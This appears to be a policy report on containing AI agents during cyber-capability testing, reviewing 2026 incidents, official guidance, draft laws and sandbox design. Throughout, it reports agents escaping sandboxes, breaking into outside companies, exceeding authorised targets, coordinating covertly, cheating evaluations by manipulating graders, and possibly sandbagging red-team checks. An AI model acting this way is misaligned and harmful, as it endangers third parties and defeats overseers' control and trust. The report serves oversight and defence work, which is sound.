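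Lu concludes that controls designed for released products are in the wrong place for evaluations. A released product should block an unsafe action at once, but an evaluator may want to let the action continue to see what the agent does next. This is safe only behind an outer boundary that holds when the inner controls are off. Lu adds four other measures. Several supervisors, human or AI, judge risky actions from different angles. An independent verifier checks that each control blocks what it should. A monitor records the agent's behaviour without feeding anything back to it. A coordinated shutdown also stops any work that the agent has delegated or scheduled for later.

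This design relies on controls that don't need to be as clever as the agent. A network rule can block internet access whatever the agent is planning. That makes a written standard more feasible, since inspectors could check the rule without predicting the model's behavior. The weak point is the software that enforces the rule, and in OpenAI's case the agents found flaws in that software. Lu reports no trial of the design.

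*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a Monte Carlo study, which simulated the Hugging Face incident many times with random variation. Strong network isolation reduced the chances of escape, but weak credentials left other routes open, and monitoring shortened intrusions without removing the agent's access. The paper recommends treating a cyber-capable agent under test as a hostile workload, software that its operators assume will attack them. The researchers present their results, which depend on the probabilities they chose, as practical guidance rather than a forecast.

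### How the arguments fare against the record

Much of the case for common rules rests on fairness, because the developer gets the knowledge from a private test while outsiders bear part of the risk. Lu notes that evaluations can harm organisations that do not train, evaluate or host the model. This has happened to Hugging Face, the open-source maintainers and the Philadelphia police, none of whom were asked to take part. AISI, quoted in Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, called this a "shift in the risk landscape", because harm can now come from internal research as well as from the misuse of public models. In December, Parnes (2026) complained in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that even the new US guidance leaves victims exposed.

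Fairness alone doesn't require every tester to follow the same procedure, since a government could make testers pay for the damage they cause and leave the precautions to them. But the threat of a lawsuit gives a careless tester little reason to improve when victims don't notice break-ins and so can't claim compensation. Check Point's *Three AI security disclosures, fourteen days* reports that two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure noticed nothing. Common duties to keep records, search them and notify victims would help victims find out and seek compensation.

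The danger that one contractor's mistake will affect several developers is also well documented. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as users of Irregular, and Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) adds Meta to the developers whose models were involved in the incidents. But these four developers could put the same clause in their contracts without an industry-wide body, specifying who checks the connection, which Anthropic and Irregular failed to settle. The argument about shared contractors also doesn't apply to AISI's incident or the Hugging Face attack, which happened in environments the testers ran themselves.

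Lu wants evaluators to share infrastructure and evidence about how well its controls work, so that countries and organisations with little money can test safely without building everything themselves. Irregular's unchecked environment shows how such sharing could fail. Lu accepts that researchers still have to work out when one team can safely reuse another's findings.

AISI's outdated decision on internet access is the strongest support for regular review. AISI says that open internet access and disabled classifiers "have been common practice in frontier AI evaluations". So testers already had an informal common process, and it included the same mistake.

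AISI had plenty of warning that agents were getting harder to manage. In March it released a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. In April it reported that an agent inside one of its own sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. On 21 July, a week before its security team raised the alarm, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. AISI mainly lacked a fixed occasion for acting on this evidence. A standard could provide one by requiring a fresh decision for each new model. But a committee writing down common practice in the spring of 2026 might have approved open access.

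Another complaint is that one company's lessons don't reach the others. According to *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), OpenAI first saw disallowed internet access about eight weeks before it disclosed this publicly. The delay probably did some harm, because an earlier announcement might have prompted Anthropic to search its own records sooner.

However, news of earlier incidents did not prevent later ones. Booth reports that Anthropic had disclosed in April that an internal deployment of Mythos had gained unauthorised access, which a researcher discovered when the model sent an email. AISI's agents began acting out of bounds four days after OpenAI's announcement, and Anthropic's warning to Irregular apparently did not protect OpenAI's test there. A reporting rule would do more good if it also required those who receive a warning to check their own systems.

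Results are hard to compare, but this mostly supports a different kind of standard. Siddik notes that cyber benchmarks differ in their tasks, the software around the agent and what counts as success. AISI found that raising the cap on computing power changes a model's measured ability and how fast the field seems to advance. GPT-6 Astra's results are also hard to compare. It had a perfect record in OpenAI's test of whether models stay within the authorised target. Yet in AISI's simulations, published on 28 September, it attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

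Both findings can be true because the tests differ, but they would lead an engineer deciding how tightly to contain Astra to opposite conclusions. Agreement on who watches a test would not resolve that conflict. Common measurements might, and state evaluators are already working on them. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first best-practice document from a network of institutes in July. A process standard could still require testers to publish the time limit, network access and filter settings behind each score. Better containment would also make some scores more accurate, because an agent that steals the answers hasn't shown that it can solve the task.

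The argument from competition has the least evidence behind it. In theory, a company that stops to repair its test environment loses time to one that carries on, so each has a reason to take fewer precautions unless all must stop. Cotra's insistence on uniform enforcement fits this reasoning. AISI halted its riskiest evaluations for about two months, while OpenAI resumed two days after finding the administrator-level break-in. This contrast is weak evidence of competitive pressure, because AISI has no product to launch and OpenAI has not said that a rival's schedule influenced its decision. Anthropic, which does compete with OpenAI, stopped all its cyber evaluations in July without any rule requiring it. If the argument is right, it weakens the case for voluntary standards, because the company most tempted to skip the precautions is also the least likely to sign up.

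### Where the callers disagree

AISI's preference for voluntary practice has support in Washington. The White House and leading AI companies have released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the commitment as a path towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. The ten practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) are also voluntary.

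The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access to models nor disclosure of incidents, and lists weak controls on containment before release among ten gaps in British policy. Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the state's RAISE Act, told his followers that he was glad OpenAI had disclosed the attack but that "The law shouldn't give them a choice". Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, suggests a narrower duty, with Congress requiring companies to report incidents. There is good support for this in the record. Victims will still need to know about break-ins, even though technical precautions may have to be rewritten every few months.

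Security specialists disagree about isolation. Sidhu wants models physically cut off, while Lahav wants some of them to have controlled access to real networks. Federico Charosky of the security firm Quorum Cyber told Bloomberg that models are already being tested on the internet, "intentionally or not", and that nobody can undo this. That was true over the summer, but it is a poor reason to continue. Lu proposes a compromise in which a simulated outside system sits between the inner sandbox and the outer boundary, so that an agent that breaks out has something to interact with and the evaluator can watch what it does. Whether a simulation is good enough depends on how much a live connection changes the result, and Lahav gave Bloomberg no figure for that.

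The deepest disagreement is about what went wrong. Thallam blames faulty test environments and argues that cybersecurity standards from several years ago would have prevented the failures. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) similarly treats much of the near-term danger as a problem of containment and deployment, which any organisation can work on without owning a frontier model. Cotra calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will keep looking for holes if their motives stay the same. She was struck that OpenAI's agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers, and turned to studying and manipulating the system that would score them.

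Thallam's diagnosis fits the Irregular cases well, since an ordinary connection check would have exposed the fault. It only partly fits OpenAI's case. Giving many jobs a single login to a shared service was an old-fashioned mistake, but the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws. Cotra's view explains why the agents were looking for flaws at all. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, adds that laboratories locked their systems down quickly after the summer, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up.

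Engineers could write a standard for test environments now, because an inspector can examine a network, test its outbound connections and read its logs. Nobody has an equally dependable way to inspect an agent's motives, so Cotra asks for a new science as well as rules.

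## What rules exist already, and who could turn them into a standard?

By December 2026, the United States and Australia had both published voluntary advice on running these tests safely. The European Union has binding law on the most capable models, but its drafters were thinking mainly of models on the market. Somebody would still have to turn this material into a common standard, and none of the candidates has both the expertise to write one and the power to enforce it.

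### Advice on running the test

The most detailed official text is the ten key practices of 16 October, written by three US bodies: CAISSI, which belongs to the standards agency NIST; the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They refer to "super intelligence", which Johnson explains is simply the government's preferred term for AI. The practices apply to agents that already exist.

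NIST, NSA and CISA address their advice to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that the advice is meant especially for unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. ExploitGym fits that description closely. The agencies were also right to include training, because OpenAI's trouble began there.

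The practices follow the course of an incident. Two deal with preparation, two with detection and two with response. The seventh covers checking and strengthening containment before agents resume work, and the last three cover telling affected parties, the government and the public.

The agencies define a control incident as one or more agents taking significant actions that nobody instructed, and thereby breaching limits that the operator set to define the task or to keep humans in charge. The limits can be implicit, which matters because several of the 2026 prompts did not explicitly prohibit anything. An incident does not have to affect outsiders. By this definition, OpenAI had a control incident on 26 June, when agents gained administrator rights over the package service, about two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face.

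The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the harm, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. The harm in a control incident may not involve hacking. An agent could cause one by making an unauthorised payment or contacting a stranger without permission. The false tip to the Philadelphia police probably qualifies, though someone would have to decide whether one web form was "significant". If an attacker tricks an agent with planted instructions, however, the agencies treat the agent's resulting actions as instructed.

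A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, someone might leave a test machine connected to the internet by mistake, and the agent might happen not to use the connection. Under this definition, Anthropic would have had good reason to count all its internet-connected runs at Irregular, but its July account does not give that number.

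Two laboratories could still classify the same event differently, because the agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores and leave further work on scoring for later. The agencies also describe incidents inconsistently. In a statement four days after the practices, NSA (2026) referred to actions "with real-world impacts" that fall outside the user's intent. A developer could use that wording to argue that the June break-in, which stayed inside OpenAI's own network, was not an incident.

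The practices are voluntary, and the wording of some would make them hard to enforce even if they were mandatory. For example, the agencies recommend a strict allowlist "where possible", so an inspector could hardly fail a laboratory for lacking one. That flexibility is reasonable in a first version, because the agencies expect new technical solutions to keep changing how organisations carry out the practices, and a rigid rule could soon be out of date.

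The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published its own advice on 12 November. *Securing AI testing environments* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) covers tests of cyber capability and tests of AI that an organisation plans to use in its cyber defence. It concentrates on higher-risk tests, where an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or where testers have reduced its safeguards. It does not cover the security of production systems, where agents do their everyday work.

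The Australian advice begins with the test environment, whereas the Americans organised theirs around incidents. The directorate lists four main actions:

- work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access
- limit permissions, and use short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke
- test the emergency shutdown
- fix weaknesses and apply the lessons of earlier incidents and evaluations

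It also cautions against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. This is good advice, since Anthropic's instructions had a gap in the case of the police tip, and nobody had told the agents in AISI's tests to leave outsiders alone. The first action might also have led AISI to reconsider its open connection if AISI had repeated the exercise for each new model.

The directorate wrote mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests, and its intended readers include small businesses and government bodies as well as large organisations. That range is useful because a company trying out a security agent may know much less about containment than a frontier laboratory does. But none of the developers whose models escaped in 2026 is Australian, and the directorate cannot make them read the document.

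### Agreements on measurement

Other official work from the summer of 2026 covers what to measure rather than how to run the test. In July, for example, AISI announced a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes. The document has no legal force.

The White House also has a testing framework. The administration said on 3 August that the framework was finished, but did not release the document, the metrics or a start date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, the tests assess advanced American models' hacking ability before public release, and developers may decline to take part.

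Stanciuc traces the framework to an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. This is almost certainly Executive Order 14409, which dates from the same month and sets up the same kind of voluntary cyber testing. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes how the order works. National-security agencies use classified benchmarks of hacking ability to identify "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before the models go to selected "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

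The order authorises the director of the NSA to set the classified threshold and decide which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outsider could catch a mistake. It wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluations before the agencies make the final decision. These centres have the advantage of taking no money from the developers whose models they would assess. But they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers, because they already work for the agencies whose judgement they would be checking.

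The government is justified in keeping its test questions secret, because developers could train models on published questions and hostile states would learn what worries American officials. The case for keeping rules of conduct secret is much weaker. An instruction to check every outbound connection before a test, for example, reveals little, and evaluators without a security clearance need to be able to read it. The 30 days of access also mean that the government itself runs potentially dangerous tests, with the same risk of accidents as AISI.

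### What European law requires

The EU has gone furthest in backing evaluation duties with penalties. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (broadly the most capable ones) must evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, reduce the risks they find, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

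The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, and signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

Signatories to the code agree to use qualified evaluation teams and to give them adequate time, computing power and access, including access to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. Tests of models with reduced safeguards are also the kind that escaped containment in 2026. Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone suitable.

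The code's security commitments offer only partial protection against that. They are mainly meant to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to keep the model from copying itself elsewhere. In the accidents of 2026, as far as the companies have reported, the weights stayed in place and the agents did damage through an ordinary network connection. Guarding the weights well would not by itself stop a developer's agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

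It is also unclear how much pre-release testing the Act covers. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". A sandboxed test that accidentally reaches a real company doesn't clearly fit either category. The code suggests that such tests are covered, since signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development. The Commission and a developer could dispute at length whether an accident like OpenAI's breached the Act.

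California, New York and Illinois also have binding laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Where the documents leave gaps

A process standard would have to cover at least containment, monitoring, sign-off and reporting. The official documents cover them unevenly.

| | Legal force | Containment | Monitoring | Sign-off | Reporting |
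|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NIST, NSA and CISA** | Voluntary | Covered | Covered | Restart covered. Gap: no practice devoted to approving the first run | Covered: affected parties, government, public |
| ***Securing AI testing environments*** | Voluntary | Covered | Covered | Written for leaders who authorise tests | Incident planning covered. Gap: telling outsiders is not a key action |
| **White House framework** | Voluntary | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
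| **EU code of practice** | Voluntary, but a route to complying with binding law | Gap: mainly protects the model's weights | Gap: mainly concerns released models | Developer decides whether the risk is acceptable | Covered: serious incidents, to the Commission |

The existing rules are weakest on sign-off. Both sets of national guidance involve senior people but don't establish whose approval a particular test needs or what evidence that person must see. The EU code leaves the decision to the developer. OpenAI's on-call staff could have followed all this advice in general terms and still let the evaluation continue on 27 June.

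The documents also don't settle who is responsible when several organisations share a test. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the duties of developers, deployers and users as future work. NIST should add evaluators and testing contractors to that list, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular about the internet connection led to Anthropic's models getting online.

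### Who could write the standard

CAISSI is in the best position to start work on a standard. It has already co-written a text, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 puts its parent agency, NIST, in charge of working with the AI and cybersecurity industries on standards and response frameworks (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). NIST can also gather the people it needs. More than 400 people attended its workshop on AI incidents in May, two months before the Hugging Face breach. The agency now plans to update its general guide to incident response and to consider new resources for model developers.

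NIST can't fine anyone, so its recommendations are binding only when a body with the power to enforce them adopts them. NIST Special Publication 800-171 covers how contractors protect sensitive government information, and the Defense Department made it compulsory for many of its suppliers by writing it into their contracts. The same could happen with the key practices, which the NSA already calls "particularly crucial" for people defending national-security systems and the defence industry. A developer that sells to the Pentagon would find it hard to refuse a contract clause requiring them, but an evaluator or developer with no federal business could ignore them.

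The US government has not settled which of its agencies should lead. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* on 5 October that CISA was absent from the government's newest AI security project. Eleven days later, CISA put its name to the key practices. If one agency writes the rules, another runs the classified tests and the White House sets its own deadlines, developers may get three sets of instructions.

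One of those deadlines could unintentionally create a standard. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Auditors need something to audit against, and the key practices are the obvious choice. But each auditor would have to decide what "where possible" requires, and a developer could choose a lenient one. CAISSI could prevent much of this by publishing pass-or-fail criteria for the few practices that an inspector can check, such as whether the agent can reach an outside address.

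People also disagree about who is qualified to audit. Johnson reports complaints that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on little-known nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research when they could hire established cybersecurity or incident-response firms. METR's staff know how agents behave and how to read their transcripts, while an incident-response firm knows how to trace an intruder through a network. The Hugging Face investigation needed both kinds of expertise, and a standard could require both without naming particular organizations.

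AISI has more direct experience of these tests than most of the candidates, and the international network gives it a way to reach other governments' institutes. But it doesn't want to mandate requirements and has no legal power to do so, and a strict British standard might reduce its access to models. AISI would be a good source of technical content for a standard that somebody else enforces.

Formal standards bodies could give the rules wider legitimacy, because a victim such as Hugging Face could sit on the drafting committee. But they are slow. An ISO standard usually takes three years, which would span several generations of models. ISO can issue an interim document, called a Publicly Available Specification, with less agreement than a full standard needs. In Europe, the AI Act provides a strong incentive to finish a standard, because a developer that follows a harmonised standard (one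 that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

The developers could act faster on their own. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry body for safety work. The Forum was on the agenda in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the slides from the May workshop. The slides distinguish information sharing, a continuing exchange that helps everyone prevent accidents, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a government body. The Forum is well suited to information sharing. It could circulate a warning about a faulty test environment within hours and agree on a connection check within weeks.

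It is poorly suited to deciding how strict the rules should be, because its members would bear the burden of every precaution while the benefits would go largely to outsiders who have no vote. Many of the advocacy groups that follow AI distrust the companies on this point. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others wrote that the companies' voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow. They asked for standards that "the government, not AI companies" would set and for mandatory, independent audits. They also asked Congress not to override stronger state laws.

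### Proposals for new law

Legislators have the power that the other possible standard-setters lack, and by early December they had three serious bills to work from. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

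| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| **Who tests or verifies** | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **Main control** | Approval required before release | No binding federal safety standards | Government-set safety standards; power to block release |

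The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to covering the accidents of 2026. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, and developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face would have a much clearer claim under such a law. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three, but note that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency power to halt a model almost immediately, but that power would help only if someone noticed the emergency and told the department.

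The bills' political prospects are improving. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and in October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles to guide both legislation and executive action (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) highlights her plan for federal testing. So far, however, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

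Some of the pressure for legislation comes from the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law for frontier laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

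Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Sacks has a point about incentives, because Anthropic can afford a large compliance staff and a smaller rival may not be able to. A costly rule could therefore protect Anthropic's position even if its chief executive proposed it in good faith. But Amodei's plan would also let officials stop Anthropic's own training runs, which is a lot to risk for an advantage over smaller companies. And the groups behind the September letter, which have no models to sell, want rules at least as binding.

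Sacks and those groups share a suspicion of rules that AI companies write for themselves. They draw opposite conclusions, but an open drafting process would address part of each complaint. CAISSI could publish a draft standard, invite comments from small developers and past victims, and explain which objections it accepted. It could also base the duties on what an agent under test can do and access, so that a small company running harmless tests would have little extra cost.

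Amodei's plan would make rules of conduct more urgent, because compulsory outside testing means more evaluations and more organisations running them, some for the first time. If Congress required the tests without saying how to contain them, it could cause more accidents.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a plan that circulated in November, would leave fewer decisions to the companies. It is unsigned, so readers can't judge whose interests it might serve. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. They would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading developers, with full access to models and facilities, to check that the safeguards match the risk.

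The plan draws on the government's nuclear hazard categories and on biosafety levels, which tie a laboratory's precautions to the danger of what it handles. A hazard scale is closer to a process standard than a score or a release threshold would be, because an engineer could look up the level and find out how tightly to isolate the machine. But testers often learn how dangerous a model is only by testing it, as AISI's Zero Energy results showed. The scale would therefore need a cautious provisional level for untested models, which testers could lower once they had evidence.

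The scale would also miss some accidents if it ranked models only by ability. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false police tip, would presumably get a low level. The hazard level should depend on both an agent's ability and the access it has during a test.

This plan would give victims less than the SAFE AI Act would. The plan's civil liability provisions come under the heading of defence AI, and they apply to companies that knowingly conceal serious risks, recklessly disregard warnings or misrepresent their systems. A company like Hugging Face, which lost data to someone else's civilian test, possibly through ordinary carelessness, would probably have no claim under them.

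## How tightly must a model under test be contained?

An engineer who looks up a hazard level still needs to know which controls to build. The most detailed public guidance is the first of the ten US key practices, which covers technical controls and has ten parts. NIST, NSA and CISA present these parts as a flat list, but they are easier to follow in the order an agent would encounter them, from its own permissions out to the network.

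### The layers, from the inside out

The list starts with least privilege, which means giving the agent only the information, systems and tools that its task requires. An agent attacking an old version of a program needs a copy of that program, a command line and very little else. Testers easily give away more than they intend. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the institute put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox and at first blocked every outside connection except those to language models. A single request returned a list that few evaluations would need, the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had fine-tuned (adapted with extra training). From these names, the agent reconstructed an accurate history of the institute's research.

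Credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, also need limits, and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* recommends making them short-lived. If a key expires when the run ends, it is of little use afterwards to an agent that copied it or to a later agent that finds the copy. None of the ten US controls sets a lifetime for credentials. Under the partner rules in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers must store the keys to the model's API (the interface through which other software sends it requests) outside the test environment, to keep the most useful keys away from the agent.

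The US agencies also recommend single-use machines where possible. Testers destroy these after a run so the next agent can't find a program, note or stolen password on them. The same control requires testers to isolate agents from one another, except for channels the testers have chosen. Disposable machines alone would not have stopped the coordination between agents in 2026, because OpenAI's agents left notes on a shared package service and AISI's left messages on a public website, both outside the agents' own machines. Separation therefore has to cover every service that more than one agent can write to. Testers should also map the ways an agent could keep itself running after the test, especially routes for copying the model's weights or using the model where nobody is monitoring it.

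At the outer edge, the agencies want a strict allowlist and a single monitored gateway that all remaining traffic must pass through. The allowlist limits which sites the agent can reach, and the gateway lets testers see and block what the agent sends. Testers need both because a permitted site may accept uploads. For example, an agent that visits a code-sharing site to download a tool can also publish something there unless the gateway blocks it.

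The other controls include written instructions for the agent, automatic enforcement of a response policy, a quick way to terminate a run, and ordinary good engineering. The agencies tell testers to design all of them assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. Anthropic found evidence for this when it scanned its recent internal evaluations after the July incidents. Its models had made use of various misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. The company also concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of containment, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several.

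One layer of containment is too few. If an agent gets past one barrier in one run out of 100, a second barrier of the same strength cuts that to one in 10,000, provided that the two fail independently. At that rate, agents would still escape in about 14 of the 141,006 runs covered by Anthropic's July review. A third such barrier would reduce the expected number to 0.14. But real barriers seldom fail independently. If two depend on the same login or piece of software, one flaw can open both, and an escape that works once will probably work in every run with the same set-up.

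OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls that should hold even if an agent compromises one workload or one supporting service. The company also removed potentially vulnerable shared services of the kind its agents had exploited.

The US agencies want testers to attack their own controls before relying on them, using both people and AI. Anthropic asks its partners to use the model they are about to test. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the exercise takes place offline, ideally inside a second sandbox. The agencies want testers to use AI for these attacks only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems.

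These exercises turn up real problems. The red-teaming agents in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, found ways to escape hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that isolate their software from the real machine), to reach the internet by new paths and to communicate across isolated tasks. But AISI points out that a model that knows it is being evaluated might deliberately underperform. If a model found a way out and didn't report it, its testers would be worse off than before because they would have false confidence in the containment, so human attackers are still worth hiring.

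### Should the agent have internet access?

Claims Journal reports that technology companies have kept their sandboxes offline for a generation so that malware samples and unfinished apps can't damage anything outside. Some AI evaluators stopped doing this. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was most surprised that AISI had run its agents without any network sandboxing.

Security specialists such as Accenture's Harpreet Sidhu, whom Alspach quotes, want the old rule back in its strictest form, the air gap. Its great advantage is that an agent can't get online by exploiting a software flaw, as OpenAI's agents did, because no software enforces the separation.

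A true air gap would be difficult for outside evaluators, though. A frontier model normally runs in its developer's data centre, and the evaluator's machines send it requests over a network. Anthropic allows for this by permitting one outside connection, to the model's API. To remove that connection, the developer would have to either install the model's weights on the evaluator's isolated machines, which would give thieves another place to steal them, or let the evaluator work inside the developer's facilities. A rule that required an air gap for every test would therefore push testing back towards the developers, whose claims outside evaluators are supposed to check.

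Irregular's Dan Lahav and others object that sealed tests understate what a model can do. This is plausible because a real attacker can download tools, look up documentation and write to a target's employees, while a sealed agent cannot. AISI also warns that stripping out detail can signal to the model that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Some tests also need outside services, such as those that measure how an agent responds to malicious content on the web.

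Neither side appears to have published scores for the same model on the same tasks both online and offline. Anthropic wrote in July that most of its cyber evaluation environments were already offline, and called for a broader conversation about how to weigh realism against risk, but it gave no scores for comparison.

The indirect evidence gives Lahav only limited support. ExploitGym let agents fetch little more than standard software packages, and its scores still separated stronger models from weaker ones. Such scores can rank models, but they don't show how far a determined attacker could get with one. Longer runs also raise scores, as they did for Mythos Preview, so a tester worried about a low score can recover some of the difference by allowing more time under the same containment. An open connection can inflate a score if agents use it to look for the answers, as OpenAI's did.

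The missing experiment, a comparison of runs with and without internet access, would cost little. If access raised a model's success rate on a cyber range from 60% to 80%, testers would need about 80 runs with the connection and 80 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in on AISI's hardest range used about $50 of computing, so 160 such runs would cost roughly $8,000, and slower ones perhaps several times that. The connected runs could go through a gateway that lets agents read the web but send nothing except page requests. That would measure the value of tools and information, which is most of what AISI wanted from its open connection, with far less risk to outsiders. It would not measure the value of deceiving real people, which no evaluator should test on people who haven't agreed to it.

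### Between sealed and open

Testers can choose among several arrangements that give an agent some of the internet's benefits without giving it the internet.

| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | What the test loses | Who could still get hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulated internet** | Invented sites, people and services | Proof that an attack would work on the real thing | Nobody outside, if the simulation is sealed |
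| **Recorded sites** | Saved copies of documentation, code and packages | Logins, replies and anything newer than the copy | Nobody outside, if the copies are sealed |
| **Narrow allowlist** | A few live services | Most of the web | Those services and their users |
| **Consenting live targets** | Real systems whose owners have agreed | Surprise, since the owners know that an attack is coming | The owners' customers and suppliers |

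AISI has already used a full simulation, for its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). It ran the model through Petri, a tool in which language models make up everything the agent sees, including the results of its commands. The agent could attack as it liked without touching a real system. This works well for finding out what a model is inclined to do, but it is much less useful for measuring skill, because a language model decides whether an attack succeeded and may accept one that real software would have stopped.

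Recorded sites suit tests of skill better. The tester copies the manuals and software packages that an agent might reasonably want onto a server inside the sandbox. The agent can't ask a question on a forum or read about a flaw announced yesterday, and it may infer from a missing page that it is being tested. Besides being safer, recorded sites give every model the same material, so later scores remain comparable with earlier ones.

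A narrow allowlist is cheaper, but each entry gives the model a possible way out. The package service that OpenAI's agents exploited was effectively the only entry on such a list. If an entry points to another company's live service, that company could also become a victim.

Targets whose owners have consented offer the most realism. Companies already hire human penetration testers to attack their systems under contracts that state what the testers may touch. But an owner can consent only for itself, and its systems connect to customers, suppliers and hosting companies that have not consented. Human testers usually respect the contract, but GPT-5.6 Sol often went outside its authorised target in OpenAI's own test, so the gateway would have to enforce the boundary.

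For most tests of hacking skill, the best combination is probably real vulnerable software as the target, recorded copies of tools and manuals, and a simulation of everything else. The agent then has to carry out a genuine attack, and mainly loses access to living people.

### What the main testers do now

By the autumn, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI had all made restricted access the starting point. Anthropic requires its partners to use a hardened sandbox with no internet access and to verify the configuration before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. Anthropic applies a stricter rule to its own internal evaluations, none of which have had live internet access since October.

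Open internet access used to be the default in AISI's cyber ranges, but AISI now expects teams to justify it. In August it committed to building fine-grained network controls into the ranges. By October it had tightened its controls on internet access, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence body.

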